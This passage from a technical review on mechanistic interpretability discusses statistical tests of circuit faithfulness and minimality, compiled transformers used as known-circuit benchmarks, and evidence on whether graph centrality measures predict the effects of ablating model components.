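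Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these conditions into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence* asks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- *Independence* asks whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its normal performance.
- *Minimality* asks whether removing each edge matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

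They applied the tests to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers and two that a compiler had written into the weights:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
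| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed all three tests were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary and John circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little loss of faithfulness, so both circuits also contained many unnecessary edges.

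Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes whenever the test fails to detect a problem, and that is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real differences. The necessity results also depended on the type of ablation. On two tasks, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit when they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they set activations to zero.

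The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it can miss two unnecessary parts that cancel out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which the correct output is x₂. The circuit has one node that computes x₂ and two that each compute x₁, and the output node applies XOR to all three. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit works. Removing any single node breaks it, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that still works.

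They distinguish four levels of minimality:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit anywhere in the model is smaller |

An ordinary search that removes parts one by one is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never makes a working circuit fail. This condition can be violated when some components push the output away from the correct answer.

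Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits in small image classifiers with software that proves properties of neural networks. They checked whether each circuit stayed close to the full model for every replacement activation that a continuous range of inputs could produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation did. Their own search finds circuits of similar size that are guaranteed to pass, but it averaged between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit, compared with less than a second for the ordinary search. Current verification tools cannot handle large language models.

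### Networks with known circuits

Nobody knows the true structure of a trained language model, so a metric can't be checked against it. Compiled transformers avoid this problem. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, and the program determines which components perform the computation, so the researcher knows the true structure in advance. Two of the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested were built with Tracr. One reverses a sequence and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are the letter x.

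Researchers could test a graph metric on the same networks. A centrality score should rank the components that implement the program above the rest, and a community search should separate two programs compiled side by side. The metric should also be compared with simple baselines, because activation size alone will find the right components if the others do nothing. A metric that fails on a compiled network is unlikely to work on a trained one, but passing is little evidence that it can handle redundant or overlapping mechanisms unless the program includes them.

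Researchers can also deliberately build such complications into a model. Chen and colleagues made one-layer transformers with known AND, OR and ADDER gates to confirm which searches recover each type of gate. The two-rule transformers from Bayat Makou and colleagues serve a similar purpose, but their wiring was learned in training rather than set by a compiler.

Well-studied circuits in trained models are a less certain check. Wang's community search, which used only the weights, put all five induction heads in the same group under all ten random seeds. A random set of 30 heads would have about a 1 in 3,400 chance of containing all five. The group also contained two of the three heads that supply the name in the Mary and John task.

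### Does centrality predict ablation effects?

Influence has the best direct evidence. In the 20-prompt test by Ameisen and colleagues, it predicted ablation effects better than direct edges or activation did. Some of that agreement comes from the design. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, because the edge and the intervention's effect depend on the same linear connection. They also changed activations in both the original model and its replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the mismatch grew over further layers. Influence that travels over long paths is therefore less reliable.

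Weights can also predict the size of an effect. For each later unit, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core neuron's output direction matched the unit's input directions. Within each model, the rank correlation between this alignment and the strength of the coupling was between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment did not predict whether a unit would oppose or reinforce the core, and it correlated with the unit's ordinary contribution to the answer about as well as with the coupling.

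*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked 324 attention heads in a single-cell model by how well their attention patterns recovered known links between genes. Ablating the top-ranked heads had no effect on the model's predictions, while ablating 20 random heads lowered its score from about 0.704 to 0.697. By this measure, the ranking was a poor guide to importance. But the score may be too insensitive to show which components matter, because switching off the MLPs in three whole layers also left it at 0.704.

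Degree and betweenness have less direct support. Zheng and colleagues showed that removing high-degree neurons does more damage than removing random or highly active ones, but a comparison of groups doesn't show how well degree ranks individual nodes. In the linear version of the example graph, neither measure ranks the nodes correctly. C, D and E have equal degrees, and E has the lowest unweighted betweenness although removing it does more damage than removing C. A fuller test would ablate every node in many graphs, then compare each measure with the resulting damage among nodes that are in the same layer and have similar activations. It would also need to remove some nodes in groups, because a node with a backup can score highly but have no effect when removed alone.
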